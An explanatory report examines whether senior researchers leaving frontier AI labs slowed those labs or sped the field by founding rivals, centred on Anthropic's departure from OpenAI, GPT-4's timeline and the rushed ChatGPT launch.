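# Whether researcher departures slowed frontier AI labs or created new rivals

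## The question, the departures and how an effect could arise

Frontier AI labs are companies whose general-purpose AI models are among the most capable of their time. Leading examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since 2020, groups of senior researchers have repeatedly left frontier labs to join or start competitors. Observers disagree about whether these departures slowed AI development or sped it up.

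One view is that losing key researchers slows a lab. In Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an essay from early in Donald Trump's second term, a venture capitalist who has invested in AI for over a decade calls the risk of losing staff "potentially fatal" for an AI lab, much more so than for an ordinary technology company. The investor's reason is that few people have the necessary skill. An experienced technologist had told the investor that maybe 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and although the number has since grown, the doctorates behind that kind of skill take years to earn. Some people want to use this scarcity to slow AI development deliberately. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, an online proposal, suggests that researchers pledge to stop advancing AI models for some months, on condition that enough colleagues at every frontier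 lab pledge the same.

The opposing view is that departing researchers start competing labs, which push every lab to move faster. The usual example is Anthropic, which a group from OpenAI founded in 2021. The Decoder wrote in *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's "tobacco industry" approach* that OpenAI "ended up creating its most dangerous rival". Fletcher and Khan (2026) argue in *Pathways to AGI*, a study of how the current AI companies came about, that Anthropic's entry accelerated a product race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

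The two views are compatible, because a lab can lose half a year of work while the field moves faster. The investor in the Brookings essay holds both views, and adds that startups put pressure on the companies their founders left.

### The main departures

Here, "origin lab" means the lab that the departing researchers left. A "spinout" is a new company that people from an existing firm start in the same field, whether or not the old firm agreed or put in money. The table lists the main episodes, based mostly on the career histories in Fletcher and Khan and, for Google in 2026, on Nolan's *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (2026).

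| Date | Origin lab | Who left | Where they went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2020 to early 2021 | OpenAI | Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Chris Olah, Sam McCandlish, Ben Mann | Anthropic (new) |
| Late 2021 | Google | Noam Shazeer, Ashish Vaswani | Character.AI (new); Adept AI Labs, then Essential AI (both new) |
| Spring 2023 | Meta, Google DeepMind | Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta), Arthur Mensch (Google DeepMind) | Mistral AI (new) |
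| 2023 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI | Igor Babuschkin (Google DeepMind), Kyle Kosic (OpenAI) | xAI (new, with Elon Musk) |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | Ilya Sutskever, Jan Leike | Safe Superintelligence (new); Anthropic |
| August 2024 to early 2025 | OpenAI | Mira Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng and others, about 20 in all | Thinking Machines Lab (new), Schulman by way of Anthropic |
| Early 2026 | Google DeepMind | David Silver | Ineffable Intelligence (new) |
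| June 2026 | Google DeepMind | Noam Shazeer, John Jumper | OpenAI; Anthropic |
| August 2026 | Google | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le | Discovery Loop (new) |

Shazeer, Vaswani and six others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models. Shazeer has two entries because he went back to Google in between. Lample and Lacroix had worked on LLaMA, the language model Meta released in early 2023. Fletcher and Khan date Sutskever's exit to June 2024, when he announced his new company, but he left OpenAI in May.

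This table makes founding a company look more common than it is. Nolan reports figures from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, at least 60% went to existing competitors, with 25% going to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

### Three effects of a departure

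When a group of researchers leaves to start a company, the origin lab may work more slowly than it would have with them. The new lab makes progress of its own, and existing labs, including the origin lab, may change their plans because they face another competitor. Measuring each effect requires comparing what happened with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if the researchers had stayed.

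How much the origin lab loses depends a good deal on whom it can hire. If a good replacement arrives within weeks, the lab loses only those weeks of work plus whatever difference in skill remains, which is far less than everything the leaver would have done. Replacement looks easy by headcount. Nolan gives Zeki Data's ratios of arrivals to departures among research and advanced-engineering staff. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 people for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. Google DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026, but it was still hiring more of these staff than it lost.

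At two arrivals per departure, DeepMind would have gained specialists in language and multimodal models over the past year, even though they made up a larger share of leavers (19.2%) than of joiners (15.6%). Zeki Data, which reported those shares, described them as a net loss in the field. But with twice as many joiners as leavers, 100 leavers would take out about 19 specialists while 200 joiners would bring in about 31. The figures don't show whether the specialists who joined are as good as those who left, which is what matters if the investor's point about scarcity is right.

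Hiring replacements also fails to restore team-specific knowledge, which is productive only among people who have worked together. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, research programmes rely on trust and lasting teams, so frequent exits interrupt projects, unsettle the people who remain and leave companies paying repeatedly for the same small group of people. The effect is different when colleagues leave together. Fletcher and Khan point out that the founders of Thinking Machines Lab included people who had led post-training (the tuning that follows the first, largest stage of training) for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model of 2024. If such people leave together, the origin lab loses a working team and the new lab starts with one, whereas if they leave one at a time for different employers, their shared knowledge is lost to everyone.

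Labs can also break up their own teams. The paper on AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, names 29 authors, 13 of whom have left the company, according to the Zeki Data figures in Nolan's article. Nolan also cites a Financial Times report that DeepMind had moved most of the original authors to other work in the preceding year. Anyone who attributed a slowdown in protein research to the 13 exits would therefore be including some of the effect of DeepMind's own reorganisation. None of this reporting measures how much knowledge is lost when a team breaks up.

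The new lab's own progress draws on a different kind of knowledge, which people can take with them without the old employer losing it. Kaplan's work on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its data and the computing used to train it, began at OpenAI and became the basis of Anthropic's strategy, but OpenAI still had that knowledge. Fletcher and Khan treat moves between labs as a main way that know-how spreads in this field, and they map a network of only about 60 leading individuals and 40 organisations. The new lab can therefore gain much more than the old one loses.

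Other labs may react by releasing sooner, testing for less time, buying more chips, or moving people from open-ended research to products. DeepMind did something like this when it reorganised around its Gemini models to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic. Labs may also publish less. In 2025, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on some generative-AI papers so that competitors would not profit from them, and such secrecy slows whoever would have read the papers. These reactions may also prompt more departures. One former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who had joined a research lab before 2023 suddenly found themselves building products for Google.

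### Slowing one lab and slowing the frontier

Take some capability, such as running a month-long software project unaided, and write T1, T2 and so on for the dates at which each lab would first achieve it. The capability first appears in the world at the earliest of those dates:

T = min(T1, T2, ...)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading lab would reach a given capability at month 24 and the runner-up at month 25. Some of the leader's best people leave, which delays it by three months, to month 27. The runner-up still gets there at month 25, so the frontier slips by only one month, and the other two months of delay affect only the leading lab. In general, if the leader slips by d months and the runner-up is g months behind, the frontier slips by the smaller of d and g. If the runner-up had lost the people instead, it would have reached the capability at month 28 and the frontier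 would not have moved.

Now suppose the leavers found a spinout that would not reach the capability until month 30. The leader is alarmed by the new competitor and cuts five months from its schedule, which moves it from month 27 to month 22. The capability then appears two months earlier than if nobody had left, even though the departure set the leader back three months and the spinout never came close to first place. The net effect depends on the size of the leader's reaction. A cut of three months would have exactly cancelled the loss. A cut of one month would have put the leader at month 26, still behind the runner-up, and the capability would have appeared a month later than if nobody had left.

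The same arithmetic applies when people join an existing rival. If the leader loses three months and the runner-up gains two, the runner-up arrives at month 23 instead of 25, and the frontier moves forward by a month. This can happen without a new company forming or anyone becoming alarmed.

In the spring of 2026, one commenter on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* estimated how far other labs were behind the leader. The commenter used the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The best model then scored 160, and the best models from Meta and xAI scored 155 and 154. The top score was rising by roughly 13.6 points a year, so the commenter put the labs they trusted least two to five months behind. The estimate is rough, the index is noisy, and the order of the labs has changed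 since. If the estimate is anywhere near right, though, losing even a whole research team at the leading lab would delay the frontier by a few months at most. The proposal's pledge fits this logic, because it takes effect only if a minimum number of employees sign at each frontier lab. The proposal initially lists seven such labs, two of them Chinese.

The formula is too simple in at least two ways, which cause errors in opposite directions. First, it treats each lab's date as independent of the others, but labs learn from each other's papers and products. If the runner-up partly follows the leader, a delay at the leader also pushes back T2, and the frontier slips by more than the gap. This strengthens the case that departures slow progress.

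The other simplification is that nobody knows the dates in advance. Imagine a lone leader with an even chance of arriving at month 24 or month 30, so month 27 on average. Add a second lab that is certain to arrive at month 27. The earliest arrival is now month 24 or month 27, which averages 25.5. The second lab is no faster than the leader, and the expected date has still come forward by a month and a half, simply because there are two attempts instead of one. (This holds only if the second lab does not take away people or chips that the leader needed.)

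### Why leaving so easily becomes founding

In many places, employers can use noncompete clauses, which bar employees from joining or founding a competitor for a set time. California does not enforce them. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a company. Since 2024, another statute has applied this rule to clauses signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in California, so their researchers can resign and start a rival right away.

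Departing researchers may not take trade secrets with them, and employers sometimes sue over this. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, where more than 400 former Apple employees now work, over an alleged scheme to extract confidential information from job candidates. DeepMind, in London, is subject to different law. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, relayed reports that DeepMind holds some researchers to noncompete clauses of six to twelve months, during which they receive full salary but have no work to do. That is long enough for much of a researcher's knowledge to become outdated in a field where the second-placed lab may be a few months behind the leader. Economists have studied the effect of such clauses statistically, mostly in other industries.

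A new lab also needs money, and investors have largely solved that problem for people with the right history by paying for teams. Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion in mid-2025, months before its first product, and Verdict's *AI startups are losing talent; Are defections the de facto?* attributes this to the founding team. Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion within a year of its founding and was valued at $32 billion by April 2025, with no product on sale. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in its seed round, which is normally a startup's first and smallest.

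New companies also need computing power. Training a single frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a new company cannot build data centres in its first year. Large cloud and chip companies supply the computing, often in return for a stake. Nvidia announced both investment and computing infrastructure for Thinking Machines Lab in March 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026), Google will be an investor in and cloud provider to Discovery Loop, whose founders are leaving Google. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in a message reproduced in Financial Express' *DeepMind leads Jeff Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat powered Google* that the two companies would also collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. It is hard to call a departure on those terms a plain loss to the origin lab, because Google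 keeps a share of any gains, sells the computing and retains some access to the people.

### Traps in judging the effects

The most serious problem in measuring the effect of departures is that people leave labs that are already in trouble. In August 2026, Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months behind schedule and that several top researchers had left. The headline of Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) presents the delays as a cause of the exits. The current and former staff whom Nolan interviewed later that month named frustration over Google's place in the race and sinking morale among the reasons for leaving, along with the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies list on the stock market. Researchers therefore tend to move from labs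 that are falling behind to labs that are pulling ahead, so a simple comparison of the two would show a large "effect" of departures even if the departures had changed nothing. The best remedy is a natural experiment, an event such as a sudden death or a change of law that removes people, or frees them to move, for reasons unrelated to how their employer is doing.

Growing budgets produce the opposite error. Suppose a lab releases a major model every twelve months. More chips alone would cut that to eight, but the departure of a senior team adds two. An observer who sees the interval fall from twelve months to ten concludes that the departures did no harm, although they delayed every model by two months. Computing power at the frontier labs has grown so fast that it could mask the effect of losing almost any group of people. That effect may also be small. A commenter on the pledge proposal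 raised the possibility that capability depends mainly on the quantity of resources, so that researchers matter much less than the people recruiting them believe. The proposal's author replied that, by general consensus, labs still need their researchers, but conceded that the period in which they do may be ending.

Large models take many months to plan and train, so a model released shortly after a group leaves is partly that group's work. A strong release in the first six months is therefore weak evidence of how well the lab is doing without them.

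Finally, people forget the spinouts that fail. They mention Anthropic much more often than H Company, which former Google DeepMind employees set up in France in 2023, despite H Company's $220 million seed round. Three of its five co-founders left after that round, according to Verdict. Someone who considers only the famous cases will overestimate the chance that a departing team becomes a frontier rival. A frontier rival here means a spinout that has released a general-purpose model close to the best of its date. An accurate estimate has to count every company founded by departing researchers, including those that closed, changed business or never released a model.

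## OpenAI's output after Anthropic's founders left

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and most of Anthropic's other founders followed within about two months. The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI released major models before and after they left, and its papers name the people who did the work.

### Who left, and what they had run

Dario Amodei was vice-president of research. In its announcement of 29 December, OpenAI (2020) wrote that he had set its research direction with Ilya Sutskever, and that a handful of colleagues were planning a new project with him. Commenters in a forum thread, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, named several people besides Anthropic's best-known founders, including Tom Henighan, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. According to LinkedIn profiles, Daniela Amodei left in December, Joseph in January and Askell in February. In 2026, Keach Hagey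 and Berber Jin reported in the Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by To Vima, that the two Amodeis and nearly a dozen others had left.

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's main language model of 2020, GPT-3, has 31 authors. Eight of them also wrote an early Anthropic paper with 22 authors, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). They are Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Ben Mann, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Amanda Askell and Jack Clark. So about a quarter of the GPT-3 authors went to Anthropic within a year, which gives a rough measure of OpenAI's loss.

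That quarter included most of the people in charge. According to the GPT-3 paper's statement of contributions, Amodei designed and led the research. Four people ran the experiments in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, which uses a vast body of text. Three of them, Amodei, Brown and Mann, left. Kaplan and McCandlish predicted that a giant model would keep improving, and used scaling laws to help decide how large to make the model and its dataset. They also led the research behind *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and five of that paper's ten authors went to Anthropic.

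Most of the people who ran OpenAI's computing infrastructure stayed. The staff credits in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) list 18 of the 31 GPT-3 authors. They include all six who had optimised OpenAI's computing clusters for GPT-3, as well as Scott Gray, who had written its fast low-level code for graphics chips. Five GPT-3 authors appear neither in these credits nor on the Anthropic paper.

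Some of the people who left had run work that the GPT-3 list barely reflects. Daniela Amodei had co-led the language-model project with Alec Radford and managed engineers. Chris Olah had led a team working on interpretability, the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs. Paul Christiano, who had led a team in alignment research (making AI systems act as people intend), left in the same weeks but went to the Alignment Research Center rather than Anthropic.

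### The reasons each side gave

In public, both sides described a friendly parting over priorities. OpenAI wrote that the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research", and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wished the founders well. Hagey and Jin describe a blunter memo from Amodei's last weeks at OpenAI. In it, he contrasted "market" companies, including OpenAI, with "public-good" companies that would do safety research and address the dangers of advanced AI. His ideal was 75% public good and 25% market.

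The Journal's account, based on interviews with current and former employees of both companies and people close to their leaders, describes disputes over power and credit as well as safety and policy. Dario Amodei considered quitting after Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested selling artificial general intelligence to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council. In 2018 Altman promised Dario that Brockman and Sutskever would not run the lab, but Dario later learned that Altman had told the two they could fire Altman. The Amodeis then kept Brockman off the language-model project, and Daniela offered to resign as its head rather than admit him. Dario also felt that Altman underplayed his contribution to GPT-2 and GPT-3. When Altman came to his house in late 2020 to ask him to stay, Dario said that he would have to report directly to the board and that he could not work with Brockman.

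These disputes matter for judging how the departures affected OpenAI. OpenAI had not fallen behind when the founders left. GPT-3 had come out seven months earlier, and the first commercial product followed soon after it. Decline is therefore a less likely explanation for these departures than for those from Google in 2026. But if the founders had stayed, the feud would probably have continued or one side would have lost it, and either outcome would also have done some harm.

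The exit may also have freed Brockman to take a larger technical role. He had a small part in GPT-3 and appears in its paper only in the acknowledgments, for helping to run evaluations. The GPT-4 credits list him as infrastructure lead for pre-training and a core infrastructure author for reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from rewards. No one can know whether he would have had those roles under Amodei, but the history makes it doubtful.

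### What OpenAI released, and when the work began

| Date | Work | Who led it | Under way before the exit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | GPT-2 | Alec Radford, first author of six | Finished |
| January 2020 | Scaling-laws paper | Kaplan, McCandlish | Finished |
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Dario Amodei | Finished |
| January 2021 | CLIP, which matches images with text | Radford, Jong Wook Kim | Yes |
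| January 2021 | DALL·E, which makes images from text | Aditya Ramesh | Yes |
| July 2021 | Codex, which writes computer code | Mark Chen, Jerry Tworek and four equal contributors, one of them Kaplan | Yes |
| Early 2022 | InstructGPT, a GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions | Ryan Lowe, Jan Leike | Yes, at least in part |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | John Schulman | The method, but not the product |
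| March 2023 | GPT-4 (training ended August 2022) | Jakub Pachocki for pre-training, Schulman for reinforcement learning | No sign of it |

Most of the work OpenAI released in 2021 dates from before the exit, so those releases don't prove that the company carried on unharmed. OpenAI announced CLIP and DALL·E about a week after it announced Amodei's departure. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021), the CLIP paper, still lists Askell and Clark as OpenAI staff. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (Ramesh, Pavlov and colleagues, 2021), the DALL·E paper, shares none of its eight authors with Anthropic's paper later that year, so the exit left that team intact.

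Codex came out half a year after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. It solved 28.8% of a new set of programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) report that they collected the training data in May 2020, the month of the GPT-3 paper. Four of them (Kaplan, Joseph, Dario Amodei and McCandlish) were at Anthropic by the time of publication, and the paper notes that they had done the work at OpenAI. The result is therefore evidence about OpenAI as it was in 2020 at least as much as about OpenAI after they left.

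InstructGPT was the work of both researchers who left OpenAI and researchers who stayed. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) lists Askell and Christiano, who contributed before leaving. But Lowe and Leike led the project, and Leike joined OpenAI only around the time the others left. GPT-4 was the first frontier model that OpenAI trained without the researchers who had left.

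### The long wait for GPT-4

GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. At the earlier pace, OpenAI would have released GPT-4 in August 2021, 19 months sooner than it did. That gap is the best evidence that losing GPT-3's leaders slowed OpenAI down, though three other causes could explain some or all of it.

One possible explanation for the delay is computing power. Training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10^23 arithmetic operations, according to the paper that introduced it. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25, roughly 65 times as much. The size of the increase can't explain the delay by itself, because GPT-3 was also much larger than its predecessor, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) against GPT-2's 1.5 billion. But it is much easier to multiply a small amount of computing than a large one. Epoch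 AI also estimates that the computing used for frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. At that pace a 65-fold increase takes 31 to 36 months, and GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3. By that measure, GPT-4 was about on time and GPT-3 was early. This match is weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI's own models help set the trend and the GPT-4 figure is an estimate.

OpenAI also needed new infrastructure to train GPT-4. When it launched the model, it wrote that it had spent two years rebuilding its training software and designing a supercomputer with Microsoft's cloud division, Azure, and that it had used an intermediate model, GPT-3.5, as a test run a year earlier. The technical report also thanks Azure for help with infrastructure design and management. Two years before the launch was March 2021, just after Anthropic's founders left. A 65-fold larger training run probably needed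 new software whoever was there. But Brown, Mann and Amodei were three of the seven people who had built GPT-3's models and training infrastructure, and losing some of the people who built a system gives a team another reason to start again. Nothing OpenAI has published shows whether it rebuilt its software because of the larger training run, the departures, or both.

OpenAI's shift toward products may also have delayed its next model, since people who build and support products are not training models. OpenAI had started selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and when it announced Amodei's exit, it put Mira Murati in charge of research, product and partnerships together. The shift can't be treated as wholly separate from the exit, because the people who left were the faction that wanted less product work. If their absence made the shift sharper, part of any delay it caused is an effect of the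 departure.

GPT-4's release date also overstates how long the technical work took. OpenAI had finished training the model by August 2022, 27 months after the GPT-3 paper, and spent the next seven months tuning and testing it, including tests in which more than 50 outside experts tried to make it misbehave. During those months it released ChatGPT, reportedly with rival chatbots such as Anthropic's in mind. Some of the wait was a choice about when to release GPT-4. But GPT-3 presumably also went unpublished for some time after it was finished, so subtracting all seven months would understate the time between the two models.

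### Who filled the posts

OpenAI still had the leading model in 2023. The company claimed that GPT-4 outperformed existing language models, and outsiders found much the same. In mid-2023 GPT-4 ranked first on Chatbot Arena, a public site where volunteers choose between answers from two unnamed models, followed by Anthropic's Claude.

Most of the successors already worked at OpenAI. Pachocki, who led GPT-4's pre-training, and Szymon Sidor, who became vice lead for optimisation, appear in the GPT-3 paper only among the people thanked for suggesting tasks. Nick Ryder, the one member of the four-person pre-training group who had stayed, led architecture and data. Of the 18 core contributors to GPT-4's pre-training, only three had been GPT-3 authors, but 11 had been on the Codex paper in July 2021. OpenAI had a second tier of people who had worked on large models, and they were able to take over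 within two years.

OpenAI also hired from its rivals. Trevor Cai and Jack Rae co-wrote DeepMind's 2021 paper on Gopher, a large language model. The GPT-4 credits list Cai as responsible for training throughput and Rae for running research benchmarks. Barret Zoph and Liam Fedus came from Google. In GPT-4's reinforcement-learning stage, Zoph led the overall training and Fedus led data collection. These hires make the departure of Anthropic's founders look less damaging to OpenAI than it was to the field, because they shifted some of the loss to Google and DeepMind.

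OpenAI also kept the knowledge behind the scaling laws. Before GPT-4 was complete, its team predicted the model's final training loss (its error in predicting text) and some of its capabilities, and later reported that the predictions were accurate. The researchers who left still contributed to OpenAI's work through their publications. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI took the aim of making models helpful, honest and harmless from Askell and colleagues' Anthropic paper, and the Anthropic team tested its models on the programming problems that OpenAI had released with Codex.

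The departures could still have delayed OpenAI and left it ahead, because it may have had a lead of months over the runner-up. Measuring a delay would require a similar lab with similar computing power that lost nobody. Google is the closest match, and it had lost no comparable group before late 2021. It announced PaLM, a very large language model, in April 2022, and GPT-4 outperformed it a year later. So Google did not reach GPT-4's level sooner than OpenAI, despite having plenty of computing power and no early exodus. But Google differed from OpenAI in so many ways, including how willing it was to release models at all, that the comparison can't be used to estimate the length of any delay.

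The departures were not fatal to OpenAI, although an investor has called staff losses "potentially fatal" to an AI lab and there was good reason to expect trouble. The head of research, three of the four people who ran pre-training experiments and both leaders of the scaling work left within months, from a lab much smaller than today's. OpenAI still trained the best model in the world a year and a half later. A delay of three or six months fits the record as well as no delay does. The exit is very unlikely to explain the whole excess of 19 months, because that would mean the new supercomputer, the far larger training run and the product work added no time.

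### Alignment and interpretability

OpenAI probably lost a larger share of its safety researchers than of its staff as a whole, though no published headcount gives the figure. Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Askell left within a few weeks of each other, and one commenter in the forum thread wondered what alignment research remained at OpenAI. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, published in 2017, showed how to train a system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Three of its six authors, Christiano, Brown and Amodei, were among those who left OpenAI that winter.

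Leike, who had also co-written that paper while at DeepMind, now joined OpenAI to lead its alignment team. Within about a year the team had produced InstructGPT. The team hired 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then tuned GPT-3 on those examples. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, the team trained the tuned GPT-3 further, using the second model's predictions as the reward. The contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. They preferred the full-size version's answers to the original's about 85% of the time.

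OpenAI's alignment research recovered quickly and fed directly into ChatGPT and GPT-4, on which Leike and Lowe were alignment co-leads. This was the kind of alignment research that made the product better, so someone who wanted OpenAI to have a strong safety group for other purposes could reasonably see it as only a partial replacement.

Interpretability seems to have taken longer. Olah continued his work at Anthropic, and the GPT-4 credits list no interpretability team, although such work might not count as a contribution to a particular model. OpenAI's best-known return to the subject was *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a paper published in May 2023, more than two years after Olah left. In it, GPT-4 wrote explanations of what individual units in GPT-2 respond to. Leike, Gabriel Goh and Jeff Wu were among its authors, and Goh and Wu had been at OpenAI since before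 the exit.

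## How Anthropic changed the pace of its rivals

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and created a competitor that changed OpenAI's plans at least once. Journalists have documented that OpenAI rushed to release ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic had its own chatbot.

### The rush to release ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to the company's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, dates the decision to that summer, when the company had roughly 50 employees. Dario Amodei worried that a release would trigger a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

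Reuters reconstructed what happened next at OpenAI in a June 2026 article, which Daily Sabah republished. Its main sources are four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Some OpenAI employees were already building a "super-assistant" on the company's most advanced models, while John Schulman, a co-founder, worked separately on a chat interface. At one point managers considered launching the assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. In mid-November 2022, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot and told staff to get one ready as quickly as possible. One of the four people remembered suddenly having two weeks to ship it. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

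The journalist Karen Hao tells much the same story in *Empire of AI*, her 2025 book on OpenAI, but she says Anthropic was not planning an imminent release. In both versions, a rumour about Anthropic caused the hurry. They may not be fully independent, since some of the same people could have talked to both Hao and Reuters.

If Hao is right, OpenAI was rushing to beat a launch that Anthropic had not scheduled. OpenAI knew enough about Claude to be alarmed, but did not realise that Anthropic was keeping the model in the lab. How the news got out is unclear, though people in the AI safety community guessed soon afterwards that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration. Anthropic's restraint could only calm OpenAI if OpenAI knew about it, and Anthropic did not publish its essay explaining the decision until more than three months after ChatGPT came out.

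### How many months the rumour was worth

GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched its assistant with GPT-4, the rumour brought the launch forward by that long, or by about four months if the assistant had been delayed to the end of March.

This estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and product launches are often delayed. But Schulman's chat interface already existed in some form, and OpenAI might have released it as a small experiment before March even without pressure from a rival.

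The rumour brought forward a release, but it can't have sped up the training of GPT-4 or the GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT, because OpenAI had already trained both.

Research could still have sped up afterwards, because ChatGPT set off a rush of investment and alarmed Google. If that rush started three and a half months early, the money and the chips it bought arrived up to that much earlier too, and perhaps so did some later models. But this would have shifted the whole boom forward only once. For progress to stay faster, the boom must also have been bigger than one starting in March would have been, and it isn't obvious why it would be, since a first chatbot built on GPT-4 would have been more impressive.

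On a podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that because Anthropic waited, "probably the world gained a few months" and the company probably gave up the lead in consumer AI, according to NDTV. His account seems to contradict the Reuters account because the two compare what happened with different alternatives.

| Scenario | When the chatbot boom starts | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|
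| Anthropic releases Claude as soon as it can | About August 2022 | Three months earlier |
| What happened | 30 November 2022 | |
| Anthropic does not exist | March 2023 | Three and a half months later |

The August date follows from Perrigo's statement that ChatGPT launched about three months after Anthropic decided to wait. The August scenario rests on the generous assumption that a chatbot from a little-known startup would have caught on as ChatGPT did. The March scenario is also generous, because it assumes OpenAI would have developed GPT-4 on the same schedule if Anthropic's founders had never left, which is doubtful given how much of the work on GPT-3 they had led.

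Amodei's comparison is the right one for judging his choice in 2022, and he can fairly claim that the choice gained some time. Judging how Anthropic's founding affected the pace of AI requires a comparison with a world without Anthropic. The best guess is that the founding brought chatbots to the public a few months sooner.

### Reactions since ChatGPT

Anthropic released Claude in March 2023 and then, according to Reuters, spent about three years catching up with OpenAI. During that time, it copied at least one of OpenAI's big decisions. Around late 2024, Amodei moved researchers onto reasoning models after seeing OpenAI's early success with them, according to three people familiar with the matter. Reasoning models are language models trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering.

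In late 2025 Anthropic released a powerful update to Claude Code, its tool for writing software. OpenAI, which earned much of its revenue from consumers, responded by focusing more on business customers and putting more resources into its own coding product, which reuses the name Codex. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the AI benchmarking company Arena, told Reuters that when either company releases something, people now expect the other to follow soon with a release of its own.

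These reactions are harder to call a speed-up. Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI when it turned to reasoning models, so it advanced the frontier only by whatever it later added. When OpenAI moved people to Codex, it presumably took them from other projects. Two labs that release models every few months will also often seem to respond to each other, even when neither has changed its schedule.

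Coding may be an exception, because AI labs use coding tools to build AI. *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reports a finding from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. METR found in the autumn of 2026 that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI. If competition between Claude Code and Codex improved such tools sooner, it sped up research at every lab that uses them. This seems to me the most plausible way the rivalry could have had a lasting effect on research. But coding was an obvious target, and OpenAI released its first Codex before Claude existed. Nobody has measured how much of the improvement is due to competition.

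The two companies also raced to go public. OpenAI had told some investors that it might do so as early as September 2026. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially with US regulators, and OpenAI followed a week later. Reuters reported that Altman clashed with his chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready on such a short timetable. According to DW's *Why Anthropic has the edge over OpenAI in IPO race* (2026), both chief executives hoped to use the proceeds to outpace each other.

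Anthropic listed on 19 November, while OpenAI is now aiming for 2027. So the rivalry sped up OpenAI's paperwork but not its listing. It also affected private fundraising. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, two people told Reuters in October that OpenAI was moving quickly to secure investors' commitments before Anthropic's shares began trading.

### Anthropic's position at the end of 2026

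Anthropic is now a frontier rival, and on some measures it is ahead of OpenAI, the lab its founders left. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first on its overall index in late September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November. In *AI #194*, an early review, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recommends Fable 5.2 for the hardest and most complex tasks but doubts that it is better than Opus 5.5 for everyday use.

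Its revenue has grown just as fast. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, citing company disclosures, puts run-rate revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) at about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later. Around 250 customers had each brought in at least $10 million over the previous year.

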